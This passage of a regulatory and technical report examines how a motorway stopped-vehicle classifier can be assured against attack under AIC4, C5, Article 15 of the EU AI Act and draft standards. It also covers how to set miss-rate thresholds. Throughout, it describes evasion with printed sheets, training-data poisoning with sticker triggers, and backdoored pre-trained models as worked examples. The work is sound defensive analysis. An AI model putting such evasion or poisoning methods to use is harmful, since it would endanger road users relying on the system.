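Few companies have publicised AIC4 audits. Cognigy announced one in about May 2021 and described large demand from other companies. Riepl's *Trustworthy AI for your customer dialogs* reports another at Deutsche Telekom, whose chatbot service uses Cognigy's software. Neither announcement describes an attack test or its result. Cognigy doesn't state the type of its attestation, and BSI had published the catalogue only three months before Cognigy's announcement, which left little time for a second phase. Deutsche Telekom was still advertising the AIC4 criteria in a sales flyer from around December 2025.

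C5 has spread much further. The 2025 C5 Type 2 report for AWS, Amazon's cloud business, covers 183 services. According to the audit firm Rödl & Partner (2025), German law has required a C5 Type 2 attestation in the healthcare sector since July 2025. An operator is therefore much more likely to receive a C5 report than an AIC4 report, but should not accept C5 as a substitute for AIC4.

Companies sometimes overstate what these audits mean. Cognigy calls its software "Officially Certified" in the headline of *AIC4 Tested*, and KPMG offers help with "AIC4 certification", although BSI says no certification procedure exists. Riepl lists the absence of bias among the things an audit can verify, but BSI considers bias only where it affects information security. DeepL, a translation company, presented its C5 attestation as recognition from BSI, although private auditors issue these attestations. An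 operator should read the audit report, including its scope and exceptions, before citing any of these announcements.

AIC4 remains in use as a reference. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, compared its own AI controls with several other frameworks and found no gap between AIC4 and 210 of its 247 controls, or 85%, compared with 20% for the EU AI Act. This overlap in subject matter is useful to a provider facing several audits, but it is not evidence that either set of controls stops attacks.

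### BSI's later work

BSI has decided not to update AIC4 while international work on test criteria and methods is still changing quickly. In the same guidance, it promises that the revised catalogue will cover reinforcement learning and federated learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data. That revision will probably not come soon.

BSI published a new edition of C5, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*. It builds on C5:2020 and includes requirements from the EU's planned cloud certification scheme. heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* reports that C5:2026 replaces the 2020 version, but centron's auditor still used C5:2020 in a report dated 12 June 2026. AIC4 dates from 2021 and relies on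 C5 for its general controls, so an auditor who combines it with C5:2026 has to check that references such as the one to OIS-06 still apply.

Rödl & Partner wrote that the draft, then called C5:2025, extended the catalogue's focus to AI and supply chains. If the final edition kept this, a C5 report could contain some evidence about AI even without an AIC4 audit. The operator should check whether the report covers evasion and poisoning, since a requirement on AI could simply be a control on how the provider's staff use AI tools.

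BSI has also published research on the attacks themselves. *Security of AI-Systems* (2022) covers evasion, poisoning and backdoors, and includes best-practice guidelines for certifying and verifying neural networks. Another BSI study examines attacks that arise when organisations share datasets or pre-trained models, and how well existing defences work. That study addresses the supplier's problem with public images more directly than DM-02 does. Neither study is an audit catalogue, but an auditor could use both to question a provider's choice of tests.

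The newer criteria are for particular sectors. d-fine's *Test Criteria Catalogue for AI Systems in Finance* describes a BSI catalogue of almost 100 criteria in ten areas, including security and robustness, with suitable test methods and supporting tools. *New BSI Criteria Catalogues*, from the security consultancy usd, adds that the finance catalogue links procedural questions with technical tests, and mentions a second catalogue for public administration. The finance catalogue therefore seems more specific than AIC4 about how to test. However, d-fine lists no required scores among the catalogue's contents, and a bank's tests would need considerable adaptation for a roadside camera.

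## Legal conformity: Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act will be mandatory for suppliers of high-risk AI systems once it applies, whereas AIC4 audits are voluntary for cloud companies. Article 15 names evasion and poisoning but contains no test method or numerical limit. European committees are writing standards to supply that detail.

Under the Act, a company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name is a provider, and an organisation that uses the system is a deployer. In the motorway example, the supplier is the provider and the motorway operator is a deployer. The Act uses "operator" more broadly, to cover providers, deployers, importers and distributors.

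### The five paragraphs

This table summarises the European Commission's *Article 15*:

| Paragraph | Content | Motorway example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, kept up throughout the life cycle | The duty continues when the supplier retrains the classifier |
| 2 | The Commission encourages benchmarks and measurement methods | No duty for the supplier |
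| 3 | The instructions for use declare accuracy levels and metrics | The supplier declares its 99.5% recognition rate |
| 4 | As much resilience as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Dirt on the lens, or a failed camera |
| 5 | Resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the system's use, outputs or performance | The printed sheet and the yellow sticker |

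Paragraph 3 covers only accuracy, but Article 13 requires the instructions to describe robustness and cybersecurity as well. Under paragraph 4, a provider may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup or fail-safe plan. Paragraph 4 also covers systems that keep learning in service. If the motorway classifier learned from its own labels, for example, an image in which it missed a lorry could enter the training data labelled as an empty road, making further misses more likely.

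Machine-learning researchers call resistance to attack "adversarial robustness", but the Act covers it mainly under cybersecurity, in paragraph 5. Paragraph 4 uses *robustness* to mean resilience to faults and errors. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), which tries to connect the legal terms with machine-learning research, finds that both paragraphs require resilience against disruptions to performance. The distinction still matters to the operator, because a supplier could present a thorough report on performance in rain and fog as its "robustness" evidence without having tested any attacks.

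Paragraph 5 requires resilience in its first sentence. The second requires technical solutions to be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks. Under the third, the solutions must include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five kinds of problem:

| Term | Meaning in paragraph 5 | Motorway example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Manipulation of the training data | Uploaded photographs with yellow stickers |
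| Model poisoning | Manipulation of pre-trained components used in training | A backdoor in a network the supplier downloads and builds on |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion | Inputs designed to make the model err | The printed sheet |
| Confidentiality attacks | Not explained | Queries that let a stranger copy the classifier |
| Model flaws | Not explained | Poor recognition of dark motorcycles at dusk |

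Paragraph 5 uses a narrower definition of model poisoning than NIST's taxonomy, which includes any direct change to a model's parameters. If someone at the cloud company altered the finished weights, the attack would not involve a pre-trained component, but the general duty in the paragraph's first sentence should still cover it. It is less clear whether that duty covers a dishonest employee of the supplier, who may not count as a third party. The operator's assumption A4 covers such employees, so complying with paragraph 5 might leave part of A4 unsupported.

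### "Appropriate" and "where appropriate"

"Appropriate" makes the required level depend on the system and its risks. "Where appropriate" concerns whether a provider needs a particular kind of measure at all. If the supplier trains its network from scratch, it has no pre-trained components and can reasonably leave out measures against poisoned ones. But if it downloads a million public images for training, it would struggle to justify leaving out measures against data poisoning.

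"Where appropriate" does not qualify the first sentence of paragraph 5, so a supplier that justifies omitting a measure must still deliver a resilient system. Read literally, that requirement is as impossible to meet as ETSI's requirement to "withstand" attacks. Resilience must therefore be a matter of degree, which is presumably set by the "appropriate level" in paragraph 1.

Suppose again that the classifier misses 40 of 500 stopped lorries that carry a printed sheet. The supplier could argue that an 8% miss rate is appropriate because no competing product does better. A regulator could answer that 8% is far too high for a system that protects people from a stationary lorry in a live lane. Article 15 supports both arguments and does not settle which should prevail.

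### Is the motorway classifier high-risk?

Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for convenience, automation or efficiency do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The motorway classifier meets both tests because its purpose is to prevent collisions, and traffic would keep driving towards any stopped vehicle it missed.

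The draft examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* support this conclusion. In them, a system that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, but one that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering any change is not. The motorway system closes the lane itself, so it is much closer to the traffic-light system.

The classification of a version that only alerted control-room staff would be less certain. The Commission excludes a system that warns an electricity control centre about possible outages, partly because staff decide what to do and other safeguards exist. But it includes a system that recognises heavy objects on weak bridges, even though the bridges can operate without it. A supplier could cite the first example, and a regulator could respond with the second. The guidelines are not law, and the compliance company Secure Privacy says the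 Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

### Application dates

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment, in force since 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, including the motorway classifier. For systems that are high-risk because they belong to regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The European Union gave the late arrival of standards as one reason for the delay.

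A system already in service before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. The supplier can keep selling identical units if at least one was lawfully on the market before that date. But if the system is intended for use by public authorities, the supplier and the operator must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

It is unclear whether retraining counts as a significant design change. Suppose version 3.1 is still in service in 2028 and the supplier wants to replace it with a network designed to resist printed sheets. The new design could bring the system under the full requirements, while keeping the fragile version would not. The exemption could therefore discourage the improvement Article 15 is meant to produce, at least until 2030.

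### How the presumption of conformity works

A supplier that does not use a harmonised standard has to defend its own interpretation of "appropriate". Following such a standard creates a presumption of conformity, but only for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that the standard covers, as the European Commission explains in its standardisation request.

A committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC drafts each standard, and national standards bodies then comment and vote. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission cites the published standard in the Official Journal.

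One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed these steps. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as "a fundamental step towards regulatory compliance". But the standard covers company procedures, so it gives the supplier no presumption that its classifier resists attack.

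CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft standard prEN 18282 specifically to support Article 15(5). ETSI's EN 304 223 covers similar topics and is already a European Standard, but it was not written specifically for that provision.

### The enquiry on prEN 18282

ISS's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 7 May and 6 July 2026 as the dates of the enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote on the draft. DIN, the German standards institute, accepted public comments until 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC do not appear to have announced the outcome. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, a sales listing, gives a forecast publication date of 12 January 2027.

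The outcome matters more than usual because CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication. If a national body objected that the adversarial tests were too weak, suppliers could therefore rely for some time on the text it had objected to. CEN and CENELEC call the measure exceptional and temporary, and defend it as a balance between speed and consensus.

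EN 18286 took about three months to go from adoption to citation. If CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18282 in January and citation takes as long, the supplier will have about seven months to apply it before December 2027.

### From circumstances to documentation

The opening pages of prEN 18282 are free to read, but DIN charges from €149.80 for the full draft. The free pages contain the introduction, the scope, many of the definitions and the clause titles. A reader can tell from the titles which subjects the clauses cover, but not what a supplier has to do about them.

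The clauses in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) form a chain. The motorway examples below illustrate the subjects and are not requirements from the draft.

| Clause | Subject | Motorway illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Relevant circumstances | Heavy traffic at dusk, when pictures are dark |
| 7 | AI-specific vulnerabilities | The classifier gives too much weight to small patterns |
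| 8 | Threats | A driver displays a printed sheet |
| 9 | Risks | The chance of an undetected lorry, combined with the harm it could cause |
| 10 | Measures | Adversarial training, and radar as a second sensor |
| 11 | Verification and testing | Attacks on 500 photographed lorries |
| 12 | Documentation | A file that connects each threat to its measure and test |

A file like this would give the operator much of the material for an assurance argument. The reviewer could trace the printed sheet to a test result.

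Some of the definitions would affect what goes into the file. CEN-CENELEC defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation", which does not describe a conspicuous sheet on the back of a lorry. But its definition of model evasion has no size limit, so the supplier could not exclude the sheet because the perturbation is too large. The draft also defines "circumstances" as short-term conditions and puts long-term factors under "environment". On a literal reading, dusk is a circumstance, but the public's permanent ability to drive past the cameras is not.

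### Measures and tests

Clause 10 follows the wording of Article 15(5). It has a separate heading for each of the five verbs under each of the five kinds of problem, with a further heading for generative AI. For the motorway, the measures might include:

| Verb | Against data poisoning | Against evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Staff label all public images themselves | Adversarial training |
| Detect | Compare image hashes with those of known poisoned files | Compare the camera's result with the radar's |
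| Respond | Return to an earlier version | Ask staff to watch the cameras |
| Resolve | Remove the images and retrain | Retrain on pictures that contain the sheet |
| Control | Limit how many training images can come from one website | Let the radar close the lane on its own |

CEN-CENELEC defines a control as a measure that limits, contains or manages the consequences of attacks over time. This is much narrower than in NIST's catalogue, where a control can be almost any safeguard. In the table, only the preventive measures and the retraining make the classifier harder to fool, so only they could support G5 directly. The others protect the motorway when the classifier fails, and they have to work quickly. A ten-minute response is useful against a backdoor reported by a researcher, but too slow for a lorry that has already stopped in the lane.

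Clause 11 has a heading for poisoning resistance tests, which would fill a gap in the methods described so far. In one possible test, the supplier would add 1,000 photographs with yellow stickers to the million public images in a copy of its training data and run its usual filters. If the filters removed 930, the supplier could train a classifier on the remaining data and check whether the other 70 created a backdoor. This would measure how well the training process handles that trigger in that quantity, but it would not show that version 3.1 has no backdoor (G11), because a real attacker might have used a different trigger.

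For adversarial testing, the draft has separate headings for choosing the attacks, designing and running the tests, and stating what the attacker knows. Suppose that printed sheets designed on a substitute model fool the classifier 3% of the time, but sheets designed with its real weights fool it 30% of the time. A supplier that assumed an attacker without access to the weights could truthfully report the lower figure. In the operator's attacker model, the attacker has full knowledge (C3), so only the 30% result is relevant to G5. Anyone who buys the draft should check whether it requires a test with full knowledge or lets the supplier assume a less informed attacker and record that assumption.

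### Objective criteria and alternative measures

According to its scope, the CEN-CENELEC document provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution adequately achieves a given vulnerability-related goal. Two principles in the introduction limit what a supplier or operator can expect from these criteria. Under Principle 3, a provider may use alternative measures where specific techniques are not reasonably attainable, if the provider can justify the alternatives in the technical documentation. Under Principle 4, the measures aim at appropriate resilience and do not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

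Principle 4 is hard to dispute, since widely used learning algorithms lack security proofs. Principle 3 is reasonable too, because techniques such as formal verification do not suit every network.

Whether Principle 3 is compatible with objective criteria depends on what the criteria measure. An assessor could apply a criterion based on outcome, such as the share of lorries missed when a printed sheet is present, to adversarial training, radar or any other alternative. A criterion based on technique, such as whether the supplier carried out adversarial training correctly, would not help in judging a supplier that had chosen something else, and the assessor would have only that supplier's written justification. Even an objective test may be easy to pass if its goal is modest. Clause 11 includes a heading for acceptance criteria, but the heading does not show whether the criteria contain a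 limit or leave it to the provider.

The draft has no normative references, so a supplier could conform to it without using ISO/IEC 24029-2 or an attack-potential rating, although both might produce better evidence.

### Conventional security and the Cyber Resilience Act

The standard may also cover less than Article 15(5) does. According to the British Standards Institution's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI systems*, an early version of the Commission's request, from May 2022, asked for measures against attacks on both AI-specific assets and the underlying IT infrastructure. But CEN-CENELEC leaves conventional cybersecurity outside prEN 18282. Article 15(5) would cover an intruder who replaced the camera feed, because the intruder would be exploiting a vulnerability to alter the system's output. However, the presumption extends only to what the standard covers, so the supplier would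 probably need other evidence about its network.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital elements, offers another route to compliance. Under the 2026 amendment, a high-risk AI system within the scope of that Act is deemed to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it satisfies the conditions in Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act. These include meeting that Act's essential cybersecurity requirements, to the extent that the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers what Article 15 requires. The supplier could use this route for its roadside equipment and perhaps for the classifier. A reviewer should still ask for the attack tests, because a declaration based mainly on passwords, updates and encryption would contain little evidence about printed sheets.

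### Robustness in the prEN 18229 series

Paragraph 4, on errors and faults, belongs to a different series, prEN 18229, which has had its parts rearranged. In May 2025 the plan was for Part 2 to cover accuracy and robustness together, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows. The current division is:

| Part | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | Logging |
| 2 | Transparency |
| 3 | Human oversight |
| 4 | Accuracy |
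| 5 | Robustness |

The first three parts appear in Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (July 2026), a Luxembourg government list. Part 4 appears in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's entry for Part 5 gives a starting date of 4 August 2026.

Outdated references to prEN 18229-2 are still in circulation. DIN's later entry for Part 2 keeps the title "Accuracy and robustness", but its summary describes transparency. The non-binding robustness guide from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisory agency, also cites Part 2 as the accuracy and robustness standard. An assurance case that refers to "prEN 18229-2" should therefore give the draft's title and date, or a reviewer may look for attack tests in a document on transparency.

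Part 5 began less than 16 months before the December 2027 deadline. DIN's entry gives no scope, so it is not yet clear whether Part 5 will cover attacks or only prEN 18282 will. The operator should plan to use both. Another draft, prEN 18281, covers the evaluation of accurate computer vision systems and may help with G3, the claim about ordinary traffic.

### One standard for many systems

CEN and CENELEC are writing standards that apply across sectors, so the same text has to suit both a motorway camera and software that screens job applicants. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand, and where it operates. It criticises the planned standards for lacking the range of technical options that the Commission recognised as necessary in its own request. The paper proposes several layers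 of standards, with more detail for particular contexts.

The motorway example supports much of this criticism. G5 became testable only after the operator specified stopped vehicles, printed objects of up to one square metre and a particular stretch of road. No standard for all high-risk systems could have supplied those details. But the paper appeared in November 2025, before the public draft of prEN 18282, which at least has clauses for identifying each system's circumstances and threats.

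The remaining disagreement is largely about who should specify the details. CEN and CENELEC leave much of this work to the provider, who knows the system best but also benefits from an easy test. A standard for traffic cameras could set a common test, but it would take several more years of committee work. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to request further standards that combine the AI Act with the product laws listed in Annex I. These standards will probably not help a road-traffic system under Annex III.

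### Conformity in the motorway argument

Suppose the Commission cites EN 18282 in 2027 and the supplier applies it to a new version of the classifier:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G13 | Goal | Version 4.0 conforms to EN 18282 |
| C8 | Context | The edition cited in the Official Journal, and the parts of Article 15(5) that it covers |
| A10 | Assumption | The supplier judged correctly which measures were appropriate |
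| Sn8 | Solution | Technical documentation for version 4.0, including the test reports |

If G13 is true, the law requires authorities to presume that version 4.0 meets the parts of Article 15(5) in C8, even without data about the classifier. Inferring G5 from G13 does require such data, because G5 is about what the classifier does when a lorry with a printed sheet stops in the lane.

Two suppliers could both follow the standard and produce classifiers that, with the sheet present, miss 1% and 20% of stopped lorries respectively. Both could have the same presumption of conformity unless the final standard sets a limit between those figures. A third supplier might ignore the standard, test its classifier against well-informed attackers and achieve a miss rate of 0.5%. That supplier would have better evidence for G5 but would find it harder to prove compliance.

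A10 also needs scrutiny because the supplier will probably assess its own system. According to the European Union, outside bodies currently assess only the biometric systems among those in Annex III. An authority could still investigate after the system goes into service, and a successful attack would give that authority a reason to question the presumption of conformity.

The technical documentation required by Article 11 of the Act may be more useful to the operator than the declaration of conformity. It must show that the system meets the requirements, which is close to the purpose of an assurance case. It must also give authorities the information they need in a clear form, but because this duty is towards authorities, the operator should secure its own access to the test reports by contract. Small and medium-sized suppliers may use a simplified form, which could leave out detail a reviewer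 needs.

The amended Article 25 requires a provider and the third parties that supply its tools, services or components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. The supplier, as the provider, could use this agreement to obtain the access logs that support G12 from the cloud company. The duty does not cover free and open-source tools, except general-purpose AI models. A volunteer who maintains an open-source training library would therefore have no such duty to the supplier, and the part of A4 about library developers would remain an assumption.

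## Acceptance thresholds for adversarial robustness

The motorway supplier can measure how often a printed sheet hides a stopped lorry, but goal G5 only requires the classifier to recognise "enough" stopped vehicles. An acceptance threshold, the value a measured result must reach for the system to pass, would define "enough" as a number. Most of the standards leave the supplier or the operator to choose the threshold.

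### Rules on passing

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 sets out the most complete procedure. Before the assessment, the team must set a threshold based on the task, the domain, the use case, existing knowledge and good practice, and justify it in writing. The system then counts as robust if the measured performance drop, failure rate or failure probability is below the threshold. The draft gives no threshold values. Its short clause on adversarial robustness does not mention thresholds, but the draft elsewhere gives adversarial testing as an example of a performance-drop test, which requires a threshold.

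Setting the threshold in advance stops the supplier from changing it after a bad result, but the threshold can still be too lenient. A team that sets no threshold at the start of a project may derive one later from a baseline evaluation. If an early version of the classifier misses 8% of lorries with a sheet, the supplier could set the limit at 10% and pass. The draft also compares the measured rate with the threshold without allowing for sampling error. In a test on 500 lorries, a classifier with a true miss rate of 11% would have about a one-in-five chance of a measured rate below 10%.

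CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18228, covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights under the AI Act. It requires each provider to set its own objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, but gives no levels for them. "At most 10% of lorries missed" and "at most 40% of lorries missed" are both objective criteria, because an assessor can check either one.

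Under EN 304 223, system operators weigh several considerations when choosing controls, including cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". ETSI is right to include cost, since no operator can afford every defence. However, a company's risk tolerance normally concerns its own losses, and outsiders whom the system could harm, such as people in a stationary lorry, had no part in setting it.

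The draft cybersecurity standard for Article 15, prEN 18282, has a clause on risk acceptance (9.3) and another on acceptance criteria for tests (11.9). The text of both is only in the paid version, but the free contents list shows that clause 11.9 shares a single page with parts of three other clauses. That is enough space for a general rule, but probably not for separate limits for different systems, attacks and types of data.

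### Whether standards should contain numbers

Standards committees have good reasons to leave the threshold values open. A single limit would be too loose for a driving system that must detect lorries, where an error can kill someone, or too strict for a photo album that labels dogs, where an error does little harm.

Perturbation budgets also do not carry over between types of data. A budget of 8/255 limits how much a pixel's brightness can change. For text, the nearest equivalent might be the number of changed words, but inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Even among images, the same budget lets an attacker alter 3,072 values in a small benchmark photograph and three million in a 1,000-by-1,000-pixel colour image.

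A third reason is that attacks improve. Researchers are invited to submit attacks to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image classifiers under attack, that are stronger than its standard ones. A model's measured robustness can therefore fall even if the model hasn't changed, and a threshold written into a standard in 2026 might mean something quite different by 2030.

The main objection to a standard that leaves the acceptance threshold open is that suppliers set their own pass marks. Suppose two suppliers each set a limit on the share of lorries their classifier may miss when the lorries are behind a sheet. Supplier A sets 2% and measures 1.9%, while supplier B sets 25% and measures 12%. Both chose their limits in advance, justified them in writing and passed. B can truthfully advertise a much larger safety margin, even though its classifier misses about six times as many lorries.

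The arguments for leaving threshold values open count against setting one threshold for all AI systems, but they are much weaker against a threshold for a single task, with specified attacks and a revision date. Biometric testing already has thresholds of this kind.

### Limits for fake faces and fingerprints

In a presentation attack, somebody shows a biometric sensor a fake, such as a mask or a photograph. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test systems against these attacks and report the results. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) adds pass marks that products must meet to be certified by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops sign-in technology.

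The FIDO limits apply to each "species" of attack, meaning a class of fakes made by the same method. At the two lower certification levels, BioLevels 1 and 1+, the system may accept up to 15% of the fakes of any species as the genuine user. At BioLevels 2 and 2+ the limit is 7%. For remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with an identity document, the limit is 7% for each species and 4% across all species combined. The laboratory tests 14 species, with 15 subjects. iBeta, a testing laboratory, allows only 1% in its own second-level test of conformance to the ISO standard (*ISO PAD and FIDO Testing Comparison 2022*, 2022). The pass mark therefore depends on the certification scheme, even where the schemes share a standard.

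A separate miss-rate limit for each type of attack would help the motorway operator. A classifier might recognise every lorry behind nine designs of printed sheet and none behind a tenth. Its average miss rate across the ten designs would be 10%, but drivers would soon learn to print the tenth.

The numbers are workable partly because every product does the same job and faces the same list of attacks, so 7% means much the same for two competing phones. Laboratories accredited by the FIDO Alliance do the testing, and its secretariat approves important parts of the test plan. The vendor must also keep rejections of genuine users within 5% or 7%, depending on the level. Without that limit, a face checker could pass the attack test by rejecting everyone. A motorway classifier could likewise avoid missing any stopped vehicles by labelling every picture "stopped vehicle", so any limit on misses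 also needs a limit on false lane closures.

The alliance has also kept revising its requirements. A draft from January 2018 allowed under 20% for most species and under 50% for the rest. The alliance set the limit at 7% in 2020, introduced the choice of 15% or 7% in 2021, and added deepfake videos to the list of attacks in 2023. A standard can evidently publish limits even as attacks improve, provided that somebody keeps both the limits and the list of attacks up to date.

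Published thresholds can still be unclear. The FIDO table limits the rate at which a system accepts strangers by chance to 0.01% at BioLevel 1+ and 1% at BioLevel 2, but the text reverses these figures. The table and text agree on 0.01% at BioLevel 2+, where the limit for accepting fakes is 700 times higher. According to the document, the rate for strangers gives no information about a dedicated attack. Similarly, testing a model with random noise reveals little about how it handles deliberately chosen changes.

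The operator should use this method but not the 7% figure. The FIDO Alliance gives the example of a device that allows five tries before it requires something else, such as a PIN. If a fake works 7% of the time and the tries are independent, an attacker has about a 30% chance of getting in within five tries (1 − 0.93⁵). That may be tolerable for a phone, because the attacker also needs the phone and a likeness of its owner, but on the motorway the first successful attack leaves a stationary lorry in a lane open to traffic.

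### From tolerable harm

An operator can justify a threshold by starting with the harm it will accept and working backwards. Highways England recorded more than 40,000 breakdown stops in live lanes a year, according to CEDR, the association of European road directors. Suppose the monitored stretch has a thousandth of these, or 40 a year. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the classifier misses 0.5% of ordinary stopped vehicles and that one missed vehicle in 20 is hit. Ordinary misses would then cause 40 × 0.005 × 0.05 = 0.01 collisions a year, or one in a century.

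The operator might decide that attacks should cause no more collisions than ordinary misses do. If a is the number of stops with a printed sheet each year and m is the miss rate for those stops, the condition is

a × m × 0.05 ≤ 0.01.

The limit on m is 10% with two such stops a year, but only 1% with 20. The result depends almost entirely on a, which case collections such as ATLAS cannot supply. The value of a may also depend on m, since a sheet that works reliably will attract imitators. The operator can still choose a deliberately high value for a and state it, so that reviewers have a specific figure to dispute.

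### From the best attainable result

A supplier can also argue that nobody could reasonably do better. RobustBench gives some idea of what is attainable on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In its main CIFAR-10 test, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to 8/255, and the score is the share of pictures the model still classifies correctly under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks.

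| Model | Correct under attack |
|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues, 2021 | 66.11% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2023 | 70.69% |
| Peng and colleagues, 2023 | 71.07% |

The first figure comes from RobustBench's own software page. The others come from CodeSOTA's *robustbench-cifar10-linf*, a third-party copy from April 2026 that lists only three models. The official leaderboard may include higher scores. The best model here fails on 29% of images, and a threshold based on the best result of 2019 would have been easy to meet four years later.

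These scores measure resistance to known attacks. At the same budget, one network in the 2026 verification competition was provably correct on only 35.5% of pictures. A supplier could call either 71% or 35.5% attainable, so the threshold has to specify whether a picture passes by surviving an attack or by proof.

The supplier might also dispute whether a research result counts as "state of the art". CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18228 defines the term as generally accepted good practice, which does not necessarily include research that is still experimental. A supplier could therefore argue that an ordinary classifier with no special training against attacks meets the state of the art if most competitors sell the same thing.

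The CIFAR-10 figures do not transfer directly to printed sheets on a motorway. The operator could instead test five suppliers' classifiers on the same 500 lorries. If the best one misses 3% of them without closing the lane too often, a 3% miss rate is attainable. However, the comparison cannot show that this rate is safe, and it would be of no use if only one supplier bid.

### From the cost of attack

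A threshold can limit both how often attacks succeed and how much their materials cost. iBeta's second-level test allows up to $300 of materials for each species of attack instrument, enough for a silicone or latex mask, and lets at most 1% of attacks succeed. An equivalent threshold for the motorway would require that no sheet made from materials costing $300 or less can hide more than 1% of stopped lorries.

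Most of the cost of a printed sheet is the expert's time, which a limit on materials leaves out. Attack-potential points count that time, but the score falls once somebody publishes the design software. If a design costs $5,000 to develop and 100 drivers use it, each driver's share is $50 plus printing.

A threshold based on the attacker's cost works better against fraud than against sabotage. A thief who expects to gain $1,000 has little reason to spend $5,000 on an attack, so a bank can aim to make attacks unprofitable. Somebody who wants to cause a crash is not seeking a profit, so the operator has no obvious way to tell what cost would deter them.

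### From the system replaced

Suppose the classifier replaces the kind of radar used on English motorways. Highways England's *Stopped vehicle detection upgrades* explains that the radar typically detects a stationary vehicle within 20 seconds and alerts a control-room operator, who can check the scene on camera and close lanes. The *Stopped Vehicle Detection (SVD) Pre-Procurement Questionnaire* requires such systems to detect at least 80% of stopped vehicles and raise each alert within 20 seconds.

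The installed systems have not always met the 80% requirement. Highways Magazine reported that one in four installations failed the core requirements on re-testing. The lowest detection rate was 66%, and the worst installation detected only 47% of vehicles within 20 seconds. Highways Magazine's *Stopped vehicle detection hits target but 85% of testing data unusable* reports that the regulator found performance improved between 2022 and 2023, after software fixes. Suppliers would naturally prefer to be compared with the 47% figure, but the 80% requirement is the better benchmark because an existing system's poor performance doesn't justify buying another system that performs poorly.

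On that basis, the classifier may miss up to 20% of lorries with a sheet, so one that misses 8% passes. This is too generous, because the 20% that the radar misses are ordinary vehicles, while the classifier's 8% are vehicles an attacker chose to hide. A printed pattern would probably make little difference to radar, so a fair comparison would test each system against the attack that works best on it. The new system also closes the lane without waiting for a person to look at the camera.

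The older requirements are more useful for their units. The 20-second limit makes each stop the unit to count, rather than each picture. A camera that takes one picture a second has 20 chances to recognise the lorry, although a sheet that fools the classifier once may well fool it every time from the same angle. Testers should therefore film each lorry for 20 seconds. The Design Manual for Roads and Bridges' *Detection on the Motorway and Trunk Road Network* (2018) suggests counting false alarms per control room per shift, which would also suit false lane closures.

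### A threshold for the motorway

The four approaches disagree about a classifier that misses 8% of lorries with a sheet:

| Basis for the threshold | Highest miss rate allowed | Does 8% pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm, two attacks a year | 10% | Yes |
| Tolerable harm, 20 attacks a year | 1% | No |
| Best of five suppliers | 3% | No |
| Materials costing up to $300 | 1% | No |
| Radar requirement | 20% | Yes |

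A supplier who may choose the basis for the limit can choose the result. The limit should be based on tolerable harm, because the lane is closed to prevent collisions. The other approaches are useful checks, especially on whether anyone can meet the limit.

With 20 attacks a year, no available classifier can meet the limit, because the limit is 1% and the best one misses 3%. Relaxing the limit would defeat its purpose, but the operator could keep the radar alongside the new cameras. A second study for CEDR compared two sources of real stopped-vehicle data and found that each had missed vehicles the other detected. If the radar catches 80% of the lorries that the classifier misses, the classifier can miss 5% and the whole system will still miss only 1%.

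The operator can now put a number under G5, where the contexts describing the attacker still apply:

| Label | Element | Text |
|---|---|---|
| G14 | Goal | For every design of sheet tested, the classifier fails to recognise at most 5% of stopped vehicles within 20 seconds |
| C9 | Context | Settings that cause at most one false lane closure per shift |
| A11 | Assumption | The radar detects at least 80% of the vehicles that the classifier misses |
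| J1 | Justification | With 20 attacks a year and one missed vehicle in 20 hit, attacks cause no more collisions than ordinary misses |

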